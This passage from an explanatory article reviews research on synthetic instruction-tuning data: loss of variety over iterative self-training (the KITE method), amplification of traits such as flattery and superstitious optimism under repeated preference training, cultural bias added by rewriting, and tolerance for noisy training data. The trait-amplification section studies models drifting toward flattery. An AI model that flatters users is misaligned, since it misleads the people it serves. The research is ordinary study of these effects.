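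For the tenant's request, the risk seems small if an ordinary teacher model from another family writes the emails. The risk is greater when a model produces its own training data, as in SEIF, where one copy of a model writes instructions for another. Filtering the text may not help, so Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

### Losing variety over several rounds

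A model that writes its own instructions tends to write about what it already does well. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, using maths, science and general knowledge questions. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new questions, GPT-5 mini checked the answers, and the researchers trained the original model again on all the data collected so far.

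One study used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills a model had mastered. After training on synthetic maths problems, Llama 3 8B improved at problems about money and data, which it already handled well. But it became worse at algebra and scheduling, a decline that an average score can hide.

Their remedy, KITE, has three parts. It first identifies weak skills from the model's mistakes and requests new questions on them. It then makes unusual wording more likely by changing the probability q of each possible next word according to its rank r:

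new probability ∝ q × r^α

Suppose there are three possible words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and α is 1. Multiplying by the ranks 1, 2 and 3 gives 70, 40 and 30, which normalize to 50%, 29% and 21%. The first word is still the most likely, but the other two appear more often than before.

KITE has the model answer each new question several times and keeps the questions whose plausible answers disagree moderately. The model probably has little to learn from a question if all the answers agree, and the question may be too hard if they differ widely.

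The table shows average scores on four benchmarks after five rounds. Both Self-Instruct and KITE add their synthetic data to the human data.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
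| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

All five models did worse with Self-Instruct data added to the human data than with the human data alone. The losses were under one point, but they occurred even though GPT-5 mini had checked the answers, so correct answers don't make up for repetitive questions. KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Targeting weak skills matters most, because without it Llama 3 8B's average fell to 43.2, below its score before training.

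In a longer test, Llama 3.2 3B kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. Luo and colleagues did not measure the separate skills again after using KITE, so it is unclear whether algebra and scheduling recovered. They also didn't test constraints, where a model could have a comparable problem if it wrote thousands of instructions with word limits, which it handles well, and hardly any with bans.

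Personality traits behave differently from skills. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. With imitation training, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In tests with free-form documents, a trait became much stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Such growth was also fragile, as optimism grew with 24 starting examples but almost vanished with 26.

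Preference training was riskier. Roe and colleagues built pairs in which each model's new answers were preferred over the original model's answers. When they kept training the same model, optimism and a mystical, emotional tone grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. This mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model each round. Restarting is therefore a sensible default for developers who build preference pairs in several rounds, although pairs chosen by a checker may carry less of a model's personality.

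### Whose names and assumptions survive

The experiments described so far provide only indirect evidence about social and cultural bias. The public logs and the English filter favour certain users, and rewriting can then add assumptions. For instance, a model might change the tenant's "we have a baby at home" to "my wife and I have a newborn". The tenant mentioned neither a wife nor the baby's age, but the rewrite keeps every constraint, so it would pass a check against the list.

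Some results suggest that such assumptions reach the trained model. Mora and colleagues had a model adapt translated requests to the local culture, and the model trained on them did better on a knowledge exam, which suggests that plain translation had kept a foreign perspective. Changing the teacher may not remove a bias, because different teachers might share the same assumptions. Feuer and Hegde found that different models give unusually similar answers to the same requests.

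Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which political bias in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, grew over several rounds of training. Their experiments with larger models make such growth seem less likely under imitation training, but none of the seven traits they studied is a prejudice about a social group.

Developers can measure the effect of rewriting directly. Suppose 200 requests name a city in Africa or Asia and 800 name one in Europe or North America. If rewriting keeps the city in 140 requests (70%) from the first group and 760 (95%) from the second, the African and Asian share of requests that name a city falls from 20% to about 16%.

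A second test can show whether the trained model reproduces the bias. The developer sends it pairs of requests that differ only in the tenant's name and compares how polite and firm the emails are. The developer also runs this test on the original model, because any difference already present there can't come from the new data. Training another copy on data with a more even mix of names would show whether the mix is the cause.

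### How much noise is harmless

Perfect data is expensive, and some experiments suggest that models tolerate many errors. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) introduced errors into 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructions in a training set. The results suggest that such training can help models handle messy requests. This is plausible, because real users make typing mistakes and leave out words. If the tenant writes "keep it undr 120 words", the right answer is still a good email.

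Reinforcement learning can tolerate wrong reference answers too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) randomly changed the correct answers to maths problems. Training still worked well with 60% of them wrong. With 90% wrong, which left about 120 correct answers, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

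By contrast, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that performance and safety both dropped dramatically when only 10% of the training data was incorrect, and that subtle errors were especially harmful. The drop is measured against GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused part of it. Still, the result is good reason not to assume that a 10% error rate is safe.

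Differences in the kind of error probably explain much of the conflict. If someone randomly changes the answer to a maths problem from 42 to 47, the model will rarely write 47. When all its attempts get a reward of 0, it learns nothing from that problem. But a model does learn to produce the error if it is trained to imitate a wrong example, or if it is rewarded for following an easy invented constraint, such as mentioning the baby.

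Systematic errors are also worse than random ones at the same overall rate. Bans make up 5.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct, or 53 in every 1,000. Suppose a model loses 53 of 1,000 constraints when it splits requests:

| Pattern of errors | Constraints lost | Bans lost | Bans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 | About 3 | About 50 |
| Every ban | 53 | 53 | 0 |

The error rate is 5.3% in both cases. With random errors, the model still trains on many examples with bans, but with the systematic error it trains on none. An average score might barely change, even though the model is much more likely to write text that threatens the landlord with court.

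Random errors can still do harm. If 5% of the teacher's emails exceed their word limits, the student may learn to exceed limits at the same rate. Random changes to the limits themselves would teach the student that "under 120 words" is only a rough guide.

These experiments use different tasks, models and training methods, so they don't provide a safe error rate for constraint data. A developer can get a better estimate by making two damaged copies of a checked dataset. In the first, a random 5% of the examples have answers that break a constraint. In the second, the same number of answers are faulty, but each breaks a constraint that forbids something. Training a small model on each copy and on the original, then scoring every type of constraint separately, would show how much each kind of error lowers the scores.
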